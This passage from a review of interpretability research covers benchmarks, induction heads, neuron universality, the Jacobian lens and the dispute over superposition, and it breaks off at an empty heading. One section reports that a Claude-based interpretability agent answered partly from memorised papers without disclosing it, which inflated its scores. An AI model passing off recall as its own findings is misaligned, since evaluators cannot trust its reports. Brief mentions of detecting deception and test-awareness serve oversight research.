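*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns human-readable code into a transformer. For example, it could turn a short program that counts how often each letter occurs in a text into weights that carry out each step. Researchers can then apply an interpretability method to the weights and check its findings against the program. But no training process produced these weights, and a method may succeed only because the compiled network is tidier than a trained one. The paper suggests that circuits researchers have recovered from trained models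 could serve as more realistic test cases, though nobody knows for certain that those circuits are right.

*InterpBench* (2024) tries to reduce the gap with 85 partly synthetic transformers. Its developers started with compiled networks and trained new ones to carry out the same programs, and to respond as those programs predict when a component's activations are swapped between inputs. The new networks have up to four attention heads, where compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads may play no part in the circuit, and a method has to distinguish them from the heads that do.

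The collection also includes a small network, with six layers of four heads each, that performs the Mary-and-John task. Its developers trained it to contain a simplified version of the circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2 small, so that circuit is certainly there for a method to find. But if GPT-2 small solves the task differently, methods will score well on the benchmark for finding what researchers expected.

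Both projects face a dilemma. Researchers can't be sure which algorithm a network learned through ordinary training, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, they can't be sure that it resembles an ordinary network. Results from planted algorithms are therefore more informative when a method fails. A method that misses an algorithm in a small, tidy network deserves little trust on a large one, while a method that finds it may still fail on other networks.

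### Marking an AI system against published explanations

Another possible source of known answers is the published literature. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI system that investigates circuits and scored it on how well it reproduced the conclusions of human researchers. They used six published analyses:

| Task | Model | Components | Groups found by people |
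|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 18 attention heads | 6 |
| Mary and John | Pythia 160M | 14 attention heads | 7 |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 attention heads, 4 layers of neurons | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 attention heads | 3 |
| Colours of objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 attention heads | 3 |
| Remembering which box holds what | LLaMA 7B | 64 attention heads | 4 |

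The system received the list of components and had to work out what each one did. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which proposed hypotheses, wrote new prompts, patched activations and looked at where each head attended. It averaged 14 tool calls per component before settling on an answer. It then sorted the components into groups with similar functions. A second model, GPT-5, matched its explanations to the human ones.

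The system seemed to do well, though it rarely matched the human analyses completely. Then the team looked more closely and found several reasons to distrust the scores.

Some of the human answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia as attending to the previous word, but the system's experiments did not consistently show this. When the team checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of cases. If the system had reported that the head's behaviour was mixed, it would have lost marks for differing from the human answer, even though its own answer was more accurate.

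Claude had also been trained on the published research. When the team asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit without running any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and described what they did. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss because it did not mention recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terminology, and still made mistakes. On the task about boxes, it did not report knowing the published result, but it could guess a similar algorithm without any evidence.

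To find out how much the system relied on its experiments, the team mixed shuffled results into the real ones. Performance hardly changed until noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. If Claude had only been reciting from memory, even pure noise should have made little difference, so it was using the evidence to some extent. The steady performance at lower noise levels is harder to interpret. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible.

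The score also didn't measure how the system reached its answers. A simpler version, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in one go, scored about as well as the one that designed its own experiments. Haklay and colleagues think the version that designed experiments is better because it can test and revise its hypotheses, and they think their scoring didn't reward this. The extra experiments may also have added little on tasks where a good guess was enough.

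They propose a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. This gives a distance between any two heads, and a good grouping should put heads close to others in their own group. Suppose a head's average distance is 0.2 from its own group and 0.5 from the nearest other group. Its score is then:

(0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6

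The scores range from −1 to 1. For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, the human grouping scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28, and the system's groupings averaged 0.03. On four of the five tasks where the team compared the two, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree better with the human ones. The exception was the Mary-and-John task in Pythia.

The system can't pass this test by remembering a paper unless the paper's groups really do behave alike. But the test checks only the grouping, so the system could sort the heads correctly, describe every group wrongly, and still score as well as if its descriptions were right. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

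About three months later, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which describes another system for explaining circuits, repeated their warning that comparisons with published explanations are vulnerable to memorisation.

### Whether understanding can have a scoreboard

Some researchers conclude from problems like these that interpretability researchers have to build their own safeguards against error. They argue that people who build more capable AI have an unusual advantage, because public scores on tasks with known answers eliminate bad ideas. Those developers can work fast, use weak statistics and still end up with something that works. Interpretability has no such score for whether a network's internals make sense. In their view, interpretability researchers who copy the fast style anyway will keep producing methods that attract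 excitement and then disappoint, as saliency maps and SAEs did. The first safeguard is to ask where they could be fooling themselves and which test would reveal it.

One reply is that planted algorithms can supply the missing score. People who make the original argument welcome such tests, but because of the dilemma about realism, they wouldn't trust the score enough to relax their other standards. Their caution seems right for current benchmarks, since even the best cover a small part of what an explanation should do, as their makers have mostly said.

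Others suggest scoring explanations by how well they predict a model's behaviour. One objection is that we can already predict perfectly what a network will do by running it. This is a fair objection to scoring predictions on ordinary inputs, but it has less force against predictions about edited networks, where a wrong explanation is more likely to fail, or about situations that nobody knows how to set up in advance. For example, an explanation of when a model will deceive its users would be valuable because people can't try every input.

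The benchmarks have also settled some narrower questions without needing a score for understanding. Before AxBench, enthusiasts could point to Golden Gate Claude as evidence that SAE features were good for steering. Now even defenders of SAE features accept that prompting does better on this test, and the debate is about labels that anyone can check.

The newest efforts try to be more realistic. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition proposed in July, criticises RAVEL, InterpBench and MIB for relying on rudimentary or artificial settings, and aims to build a benchmark for studying how the most advanced models reason. The correct answers will be harder to know in more realistic settings. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with five dimensions of evaluation, but still list benchmarking among the field's open problems.

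Researchers are also starting to hand the work to AI systems. *SAEScientist-Bench* (September 2026) tests whether AI agents can do SAE research on their own. Agents can try far more variations than people can, which makes noisy measures more likely to mislead. Suppose an agent trains 100 equally good SAEs and scores them by targeted probe perturbation, where Chanin found an average of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021 from the random seed alone. The luckiest of the 100 should score about 0.147, which would look like an improvement of more than 50%. Scoring the winner again with a new seed would expose the mistake.

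## Do findings carry over from one model to the next?

Researchers built most of these benchmarks on small open models such as GPT-2 and Gemma 2, but many of those researchers want to explain the far larger models that companies keep releasing. Findings about small models help explain large ones only if they hold in both. Induction heads are a good test case because researchers have looked for them in models of many sizes and have had time to revise the original claims.

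### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If B came after A before, and A now appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mr Dursley", each of these words is one token, and the model has just read "Mr" again. In the simplest version, two attention heads in different layers work together:

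1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "Dursley" therefore also records that the token before it was "Mr".
2. At the second "Mr", the induction head attends to positions that record "Mr" as the token before them, and so to "Dursley".
3. The induction head raises the logit of "Dursley".

The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens, so the phrase doesn't need to have appeared in training. Researchers can therefore find induction heads easily by running the model on a random sequence followed by a copy of it. At each token in the copy, they measure the fraction of a head's attention, from 0 to 1, that goes to the token that came after it in the original. This fraction is the head's score.

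### The case made in 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might be the main mechanism behind in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and followed 34 models through training.

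In models with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared suddenly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right token, so a difference of 0.4 means that this probability was typically about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as high late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the models' errors changed. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

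Two experiments tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning. A one-layer model can't form ordinary induction heads, because they use the output of another head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could combine each token with the one before it. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In the second experiment, removing the induction heads from small attention-only models after training eliminated almost all in-context learning.

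The evidence for large models was weaker, because the team had not removed any heads from them. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the team found induction heads that also matched looser patterns. One of these heads attended to the corresponding words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Olsson and colleagues called their case for large models correlational, and warned that other mechanisms might form at the same time as induction heads and contribute more to in-context learning.

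### What later researchers revised

Induction heads have turned up wherever researchers have looked for them. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models, and the top head in each had an induction score between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Removing the top head reduced the models' ability to complete copied sequences. But removing the accompanying layer of neurons reduced it at least as much, so the head is only part of the mechanism.

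Other experiments confirmed that induction heads matter in larger models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports that removing a small share of them from models with 8 and 20 billion parameters cut performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, to near random guessing. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial task, while a model with 3 billion still did somewhat better than chance. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) found that the heads are especially important when a model has to recall items in order.

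The claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning has done less well. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of a task. To find function vector heads, researchers might start with prompts that each contain ten pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", followed by a new word. They shuffle the answers so that the words are no longer paired with their opposites, then replace one head's output with its average output from the unshuffled prompts. If the right answer becomes more likely, that head carries information about the task.

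Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads and function vector heads from 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. At first, both kinds seemed to matter for learning from examples. But heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, so the researchers repeated the test, each time sparing the top 2% of heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still did a lot. Crosbie and Shutova had not separated the two kinds, so part of the damage they saw may have come from heads that do both jobs.

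The disagreement with the 2022 paper comes mostly from how in-context learning is measured. Many researchers use the term to mean learning a task from a few examples, but Olsson and colleagues had explained that they meant the improvement in a model's predictions over a long text. On their measure, induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in the larger models, although the difference shrank as models grew. Readers who took the 2022 result to explain learning from examples were relying on evidence about a different ability.

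The two kinds of head are also related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help the network learn function vector heads. They suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

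In October 2026 another team, Kapl, Maile and colleagues, repeated the comparison on three models of up to 3 billion parameters in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. One was an ordinary model, one started with four layers and grew by duplicating them, and one applied the same block of layers twice. In all three, function vector heads mattered more for learning from examples, and induction heads mattered more for the 2022 measure. But when the team removed enough induction heads, performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model descended from two heads in the original four layers. All three models had trained on the same text in the same order, so the way engineers build a model's depth can change how much it relies on a mechanism.

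The definition of an induction head has changed too. Olsson and colleagues required a head to attend to the right token and raise that token's logit. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues for using only the first requirement, because an earlier study had found the ability to copy in nearly all heads. This is reasonable, but it means two papers may count different heads as induction heads.

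### Building on induction heads

Several later projects assume that induction heads exist. Potts credits their discovery with improvements to state space models, and names H3 and BASED as examples. A state space model keeps a memory of fixed size as it reads, while attention can go back to every earlier token. Earlier state space models were bad at finding a token from earlier in the text and repeating what followed it. H3's designers used small artificial tasks of this kind to diagnose the weakness, then added operations for recalling and comparing tokens. BASED was also designed to improve recall, and combines an approximation of attention that takes less compute with exact attention to the most recent tokens. Both designs rely on the claim that this kind of copying helps a model predict text. Neither requires induction heads to explain most learning from examples, so the 2025 revision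 doesn't undermine them.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) extends the finding by proving that the same two-layer circuit can also use partial matches, giving more weight to closer ones. Older statistical language models did something similar for phrases that were missing from their training data. The proof might help explain the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues observed.

Researchers can now also predict when the heads will form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different settings and fitted this equation:

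U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of training updates before the heads start to form, B is the number of texts in each update, C is the length of each text in tokens, and T is a constant. Doubling B reduces the number of updates by about 23%, but each update then contains twice as much text, so the model reads about 55% more text before the heads form. The predicted amounts of text had a correlation of 0.986 with the actual amounts, for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference.

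Another theoretical result may be harder to carry over. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that in a simplified network and task, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues found that in ordinary text, induction heads form after fewer training updates when contexts are longer. The results may be compatible, since a longer piece of ordinary text also contains more repeated phrases to learn from. But someone who had only the theory could easily have predicted, wrongly, that longer contexts would delay induction heads in a real language model.

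### Different training runs

Induction heads are unusually widespread, but most individual neurons seem to be much less so. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 with the same architecture and training data but different random starts. For each neuron in one version, they searched the other four for the neurons whose activity was most similar over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the similarity they found when matching the neuron to random mixtures of neurons. A neuron with an average correlation of 0.8 with its best matches and 0.2 with the random mixtures would score 0.6.

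The team called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. In the small version, about 4.2% did. The models being compared differed only in their random start, and larger differences would probably leave even fewer matches. The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. One was active almost only when the previous token contained a comma, and another in medical texts.

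The low share means that a catalogue of single neurons from one language model will mostly not apply to another, even one trained in the same way. The networks could still have learned the same things. If features are directions, two networks could represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons, and this comparison would miss it.

Follow-up work found more stability over the course of training and in a network's large-scale structure. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and removing them noticeably harmed the models' predictions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small models with different random starts and found very similar large-scale structure. One part of that structure developed differently in two of the models, and the researchers did not know why.

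### The same algorithm with different parts

A model can keep using the same algorithm for a task even when the components that carry it out change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied four simple tasks, including the Mary-and-John task, in Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. At many points during training, they searched for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. Individual heads sometimes stopped performing their function and others took over, but the overall algorithm usually stayed the same. It also tended to be similar in small and large models, although larger models used more components.

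The same type of head can have different effects in different models, so researchers still have to check. Copy suppression heads, for example, make a model less likely to repeat a word it was already about to predict. In the original Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, they reduced the score of the correct name, which made the answer worse. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that these heads mainly reduced the score of the wrong name, which helped.

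These results are encouraging, but they come from one family of models and from tasks that nearly all of those models could do equally well. Tigges and colleagues also found their circuits with EAP-IG, the method whose results can vary with the choice of prompts. Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest that extrapolating from a small model to a larger one is riskier when the larger model can learn a better method. For example, the two may complete "Mary and John" the same way, while the larger one learns from examples in a way that the smallest models barely can.

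The evidence so far suggests that different findings depend on different things:

| Finding | What it seems to depend on | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What a single neuron responds to | Usually the particular training run | Gurnee and colleagues |
| Which heads carry out a simple task | The model and the stage of training | Tigges and colleagues |
| Whether induction heads form | At least two layers in a standard model, and enough repetition in the text | Olsson and colleagues; Aoyama and colleagues |
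| When induction heads form | The number and length of texts in each update | Aoyama and colleagues |
| How much learning from examples relies on induction heads | The model's size and how engineers built its depth | Yin and Steinhardt; Kapl and colleagues |

Researchers have to establish a finding in the first row again for each model. For the other rows, someone who knows what a finding depends on can predict something about a new model before examining its internals. For example, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads did not form at all when models trained on texts of 16 tokens or fewer. Knowing such a limit makes a finding more useful, just as knowing about friction makes the spring formula more useful.

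### Models that keep changing

Olah and colleagues warned in 2020 that without universality, researchers would have to hope that the important models stopped changing every year. The models have kept changing. Tigges and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most research on mechanisms examines a model only at the end of its initial training, while developers go on training most of the models that people use. Research also lags behind new releases, and the newest of the 12 models in Yin and Steinhardt's 2025 comparison dated from 2023.

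A new model may work the same way inside as the one before it, since a company can improve a model just by training it for longer or on better data. The results from Pythia suggest that many simple circuits would survive further ordinary training. But Tigges and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and companies have put a lot of effort into it.

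Frequent changes to models most hinder research on abilities that only the newest models have. A researcher can study the Mary-and-John task in a model from 2019 and later check the result in a new one, but no older model has an ability that first appeared last month. By the time someone has worked out how a model recognises that it is being tested, the company may have replaced it, and the researcher has to find out whether its successor recognises tests in the same way.

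### Research on closed models

Outside researchers often can't make that check, because the strongest models are closed. Users can send prompts to a closed model but can't read its activations. The main examples in Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, for instance, come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model.

The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a way of finding the J-space, the directions that correspond to words the model is ready to say. The method measures how a small change to the activations in one layer affects the final layer, both at that point in the text and later. In one prompt, this effect depends partly on what the model happens to be doing, so the researchers average it over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. The lens then turns the layer's activations h into a score for every token:

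scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix that the model already uses to turn its final activations into logits, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the logits into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities form a short list. When Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

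Anthropic's researchers argue that the J-space works like the global workspace that some neuroscientists think makes information in the brain available for speech and reasoning. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. They acknowledge that the lens only approximates this workspace. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers.

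Nobody outside Anthropic can run this analysis on Claude, because computing J requires the weights. The outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment therefore depended on its staff to run the experiments and report the results. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of exchange with Jack Lindsey in May and June, while Anthropic was still changing the paper, partly in response to their questions. These exchanges gave them more influence than a reviewer usually has, and they marked the passages about findings that came after their first draft.

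Outsiders can apply the method to open models. Neel Nanda's partial replication appears in the external commentary that Anthropic published, and Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. These efforts are good evidence that the lens works outside Anthropic, but weaker evidence for claims about Claude in particular, such as the claim that fine-tuning filled its J-space with reactions from the assistant's point of view. Researchers could look for the same change in an open model by comparing its versions before and after fine-tuning, but a failure to find it would be as ambiguous as the failure to repeat Lindsey's injection result in Llama.

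A company could narrow this gap without releasing its weights by running outsiders' code and returning the results. The outsiders would still have to trust the company to run it properly, but they could choose the experiment and the comparison in advance.

### Open models and shared tools

For now, most cumulative work depends on models that anyone can download. Pythia has been especially useful because its developers released 154 copies of each model, saved at different points in training. Yin and Steinhardt, Tigges and colleagues, and Aoyama and colleagues used these copies to study how mechanisms develop, which they couldn't have done with only the final weights. Aoyama and colleagues couldn't use another open family, OLMo, because its first copy was saved after 4 billion tokens of training, by which time the induction heads had probably formed.

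Shared software makes results easier to compare. Aoyama and colleagues measured induction heads with a test from TransformerLens, an open library, and so did Yin and Steinhardt. The test repeats a sequence of 50 random tokens. NNsight, a library from David Bau's group, lets researchers read and change the activations of open models, and can run experiments on a remote server if the model is too large for their own computers. Neuronpedia lets people look up SAE features in a web browser without writing code, and now also shows Jacobian lens results for open models. A reader who doubts a label can therefore look at the evidence directly, as Olah hoped people would do with the neurons of InceptionV1.

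These tools also give researchers a reason to keep using the same few models. GPT-2 was released in 2019, and researchers were still training and studying versions of it in 2025, although it lacks many of the abilities they want to explain.

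## The cat-and-car neuron and the dispute over superposition

In 2020 *Zoom In* described a neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, as responding to both cats and cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron and helped persuade much of the field that nobody could read a network's neurons directly. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In*, wrote that he and his colleagues had misread the neuron. If he is right, the field took six years to correct one of its founding results and built a great deal on it in the meantime.

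### The evidence from 2020

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description of a neuron that responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Cats and cars seemed to have nothing in common, so someone who saw this neuron fire couldn't tell what the network had detected. A neuron that responds to many breeds of dog, by contrast, is merely general.

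*Zoom In* also showed a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across neurons that detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car signal in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. This was the original example of superposition. Superposition could explain neurons like 4e:55, because a network that ran out of neurons could use the same one for unrelated things that rarely appeared together.

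### Five concepts in two neurons

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues made the idea precise in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of artificial features x into a shorter list h and then rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and b is a list of constants. If features are common, the network performs best when it keeps the most important ones and drops the rest. If features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent, the network can store more features than h has numbers.

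Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with five concepts in two neurons. Each concept is an arrow of length 1, and the five arrows are spaced 72° apart around a circle, with "apple" between "dog" and "heart". To store a concept, the two neurons hold the coordinates of its arrow's tip. To read a concept back, the network measures how far the stored point lies along that concept's arrow. When only "dog" is stored, this gives 1 for "dog", 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. If every constant in b is −0.31, ReLU turns everything except "dog" into 0.

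But if "dog" and "heart" appear together, the network stores the sum of their arrows. The readings are then 0.19 for "dog", 0.19 for "heart" and 0.62 for "apple". After the network subtracts 0.31 from each, only "apple" is above zero, so the network outputs "apple", which wasn't in the input.

How much this matters depends on how often concepts appear together. If each of the five independently appears in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together only about 0.1% of the time. If each appears in half of inputs, the figure is 81%, and storing all five would be a bad idea.

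The toy models therefore show that networks can store features this way, and that small ones learn to do so when features are sparse enough, but not why a particular neuron in a real network is polysemantic. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three other possible causes. In the simplest, the network has no more features than neurons, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. For example, "cat" might raise the activation of two neurons, while "car" raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons would then respond to cats and cars, even though two neurons are enough for each feature to have its own.

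The same post quotes Elhage and colleagues as saying that their best check on whether their toy models resembled real networks was to compare the models' predictions with what researchers had observed about polysemantic neurons. If researchers misread those neurons, the mathematics of the toy models is unaffected, but there is less evidence that the models describe real networks.

### What researchers built on superposition

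Superposition became the main argument for sparse autoencoders, because if a network packs unrelated features together, it makes sense to train a second network to separate them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. The model's own neurons were much harder to interpret. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the paper's rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

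A July 2024 essay on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread said that superposition would have been the most important open problem a year earlier, but that researchers had since made very significant progress on it. That same year, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied sparse autoencoders to the network where the idea of superposition began, and split some of its polysemantic neurons into cleaner features.

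An SAE's success in separating cats from cars doesn't show that superposition made the neuron respond to both. An SAE could also split a neuron that detects a single general shape, by giving one dictionary item to cats with that shape and another to cars. Researchers would need other evidence to tell whether the network had combined two unrelated features or the SAE had divided a single one.

### The V shape

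Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. On 15 October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay that he called a working hypothesis. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that most neurons in current language models are understandable as they are.

He had seen the grid of cat and car images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what they had in common. He decided that the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron's responses to other images fit this reading. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also excite it, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*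 reports that it fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

The pool table and the train are the most persuasive examples, because nobody who thought of 4e:55 as a cat-and-car neuron would have predicted them. It is less obvious how a V shape accounts for the cat legs in the original description. Testing the neuron on drawings of plain Vs, like the drawings of curves that Cammarata's team used, would show how much of its response comes from the shape alone.

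HeadTopics reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. In the first version, he had made the stronger claim that 4e:55 was not a cat and car neuron at all.

Cammarata also withdrew the interpretation of the car circuit. If the network were storing the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron should combine their signals to recover the car, but he says none does. The car circuit was the only one of its kind that the team had shown or that he ever saw, and as far as he knows, nobody else has published another.

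His strongest evidence comes from retraining the network with architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn. He reports that, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original network. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks represent unrelated things with the same neuron when they run out of room, the smallest versions should have done this the most. He found instead that their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for cars of many kinds, where a larger version had neurons for specific cars.

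A modified network can be clean even if the original wasn't, so Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. He says they had come to respond to related concepts rather than unrelated ones.

### Recursive generalization

He calls this spread "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only after training might have thought the combination was arbitrary.

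thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes another case. A neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly for "pr", but also for encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. He concludes that polysemanticity is often a claim about the observer, who hasn't yet found a good explanation.

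This explanation is hard to refute for any single neuron, because almost any two things are connected by some chain of small steps, and a determined researcher will often find one. Researchers can check for this by watching a neuron during training to see whether the offshoots grew from one another, which Cammarata says they did wherever he looked. They can also apply the same procedure to random directions in activation space and count how many seem to have a single meaning. If most do, the procedure finds single meanings too easily.

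### What the audits counted

Cammarata supports his general claim with preliminary audits of two language models. The results are hard to compare with earlier figures, partly because one audit counts neuron poles instead of neurons. In many recent language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The model multiplies the activation by a fixed list of numbers, called the neuron's output vector, and adds the result to its running state, so a negative activation has the opposite effect from a positive one. A neuron pole is one of these two signs, and each pole can have its own function.

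| Year | Model | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | 1.7% interpretable by the most generous measure |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 randomly sampled neurons | About 70% with one main meaning |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | About 90% with one main job, 7% with two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

Journalists often compare the 90% with the 1.7%. The 1.7% comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, in which one language model wrote explanations of another's neurons and the team scored how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activity. A neuron could fail this test because it was polysemantic or because the explanation was poor. In 2026 Cammarata asked instead whether a neuron has one main job, allowing for small related offshoots. The two studies also used different models. thezvi, who is broadly enthusiastic about the essay, says that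 interpretability did not jump from 1.7% to 90% on any like-for-like measure.

Counting poles rather than whole neurons also raises the figure. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two jobs may be unrelated, so someone counting whole neurons could still call many of them polysemantic.

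The two results for GPT-2 XL at least concern the same network, and the sampling error is small, about four percentage points either way for a sample of 500. But the tools and the criterion both changed between 2023 and 2026, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 1.7% to 70% reflects a better understanding of the neurons.

Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers are rough. The share depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. He says he kept a figure in the essay because early readers felt lost without one.

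### Objections and answers

The first reactions varied widely. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* was also enthusiastic, but acknowledged that Cammarata could be right about his finding and wrong about what it means. Interpretability researchers were mostly less enthusiastic.

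Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata had partly anticipated this objection. He thinks the exact definition of "one thing" matters little, and much less than why things share a neuron. A researcher can work out the reason if the things are similar, but there is no reason to find if the network packed them together arbitrarily.

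This answers the objection only if someone other than the interpreter can check the similarity. A reader who sees two unrelated meanings where Cammarata sees a main meaning and an offshoot of it can't find out who is right by looking at the same images again.

Nanda also objects that knowing what each neuron detects would still not give a complete picture. In an example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron that detects pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with one that detects socks. Researchers also have to explain how neurons combine into circuits. Jonas and Kording's experiment on a fully mapped microprocessor supports this objection.

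Cammarata agrees that single neurons are not enough. He expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because each explanation limits what the neighbouring ones could be, as in a crossword. So he thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for something vague like deception. But he says it is highly speculative to think that studying neurons and their connections might be most of what interpretability needs.

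*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, includes objections from Chris Potts and Jacob Hilton. Potts said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His figure doesn't contradict the 90%, because a researcher could label nearly every neuron and still understand very little of what the network does with them. Potts's description fits the claims about language models better than it fits the retraining of InceptionV1, an experiment that other people can repeat.

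### Tests since the essay

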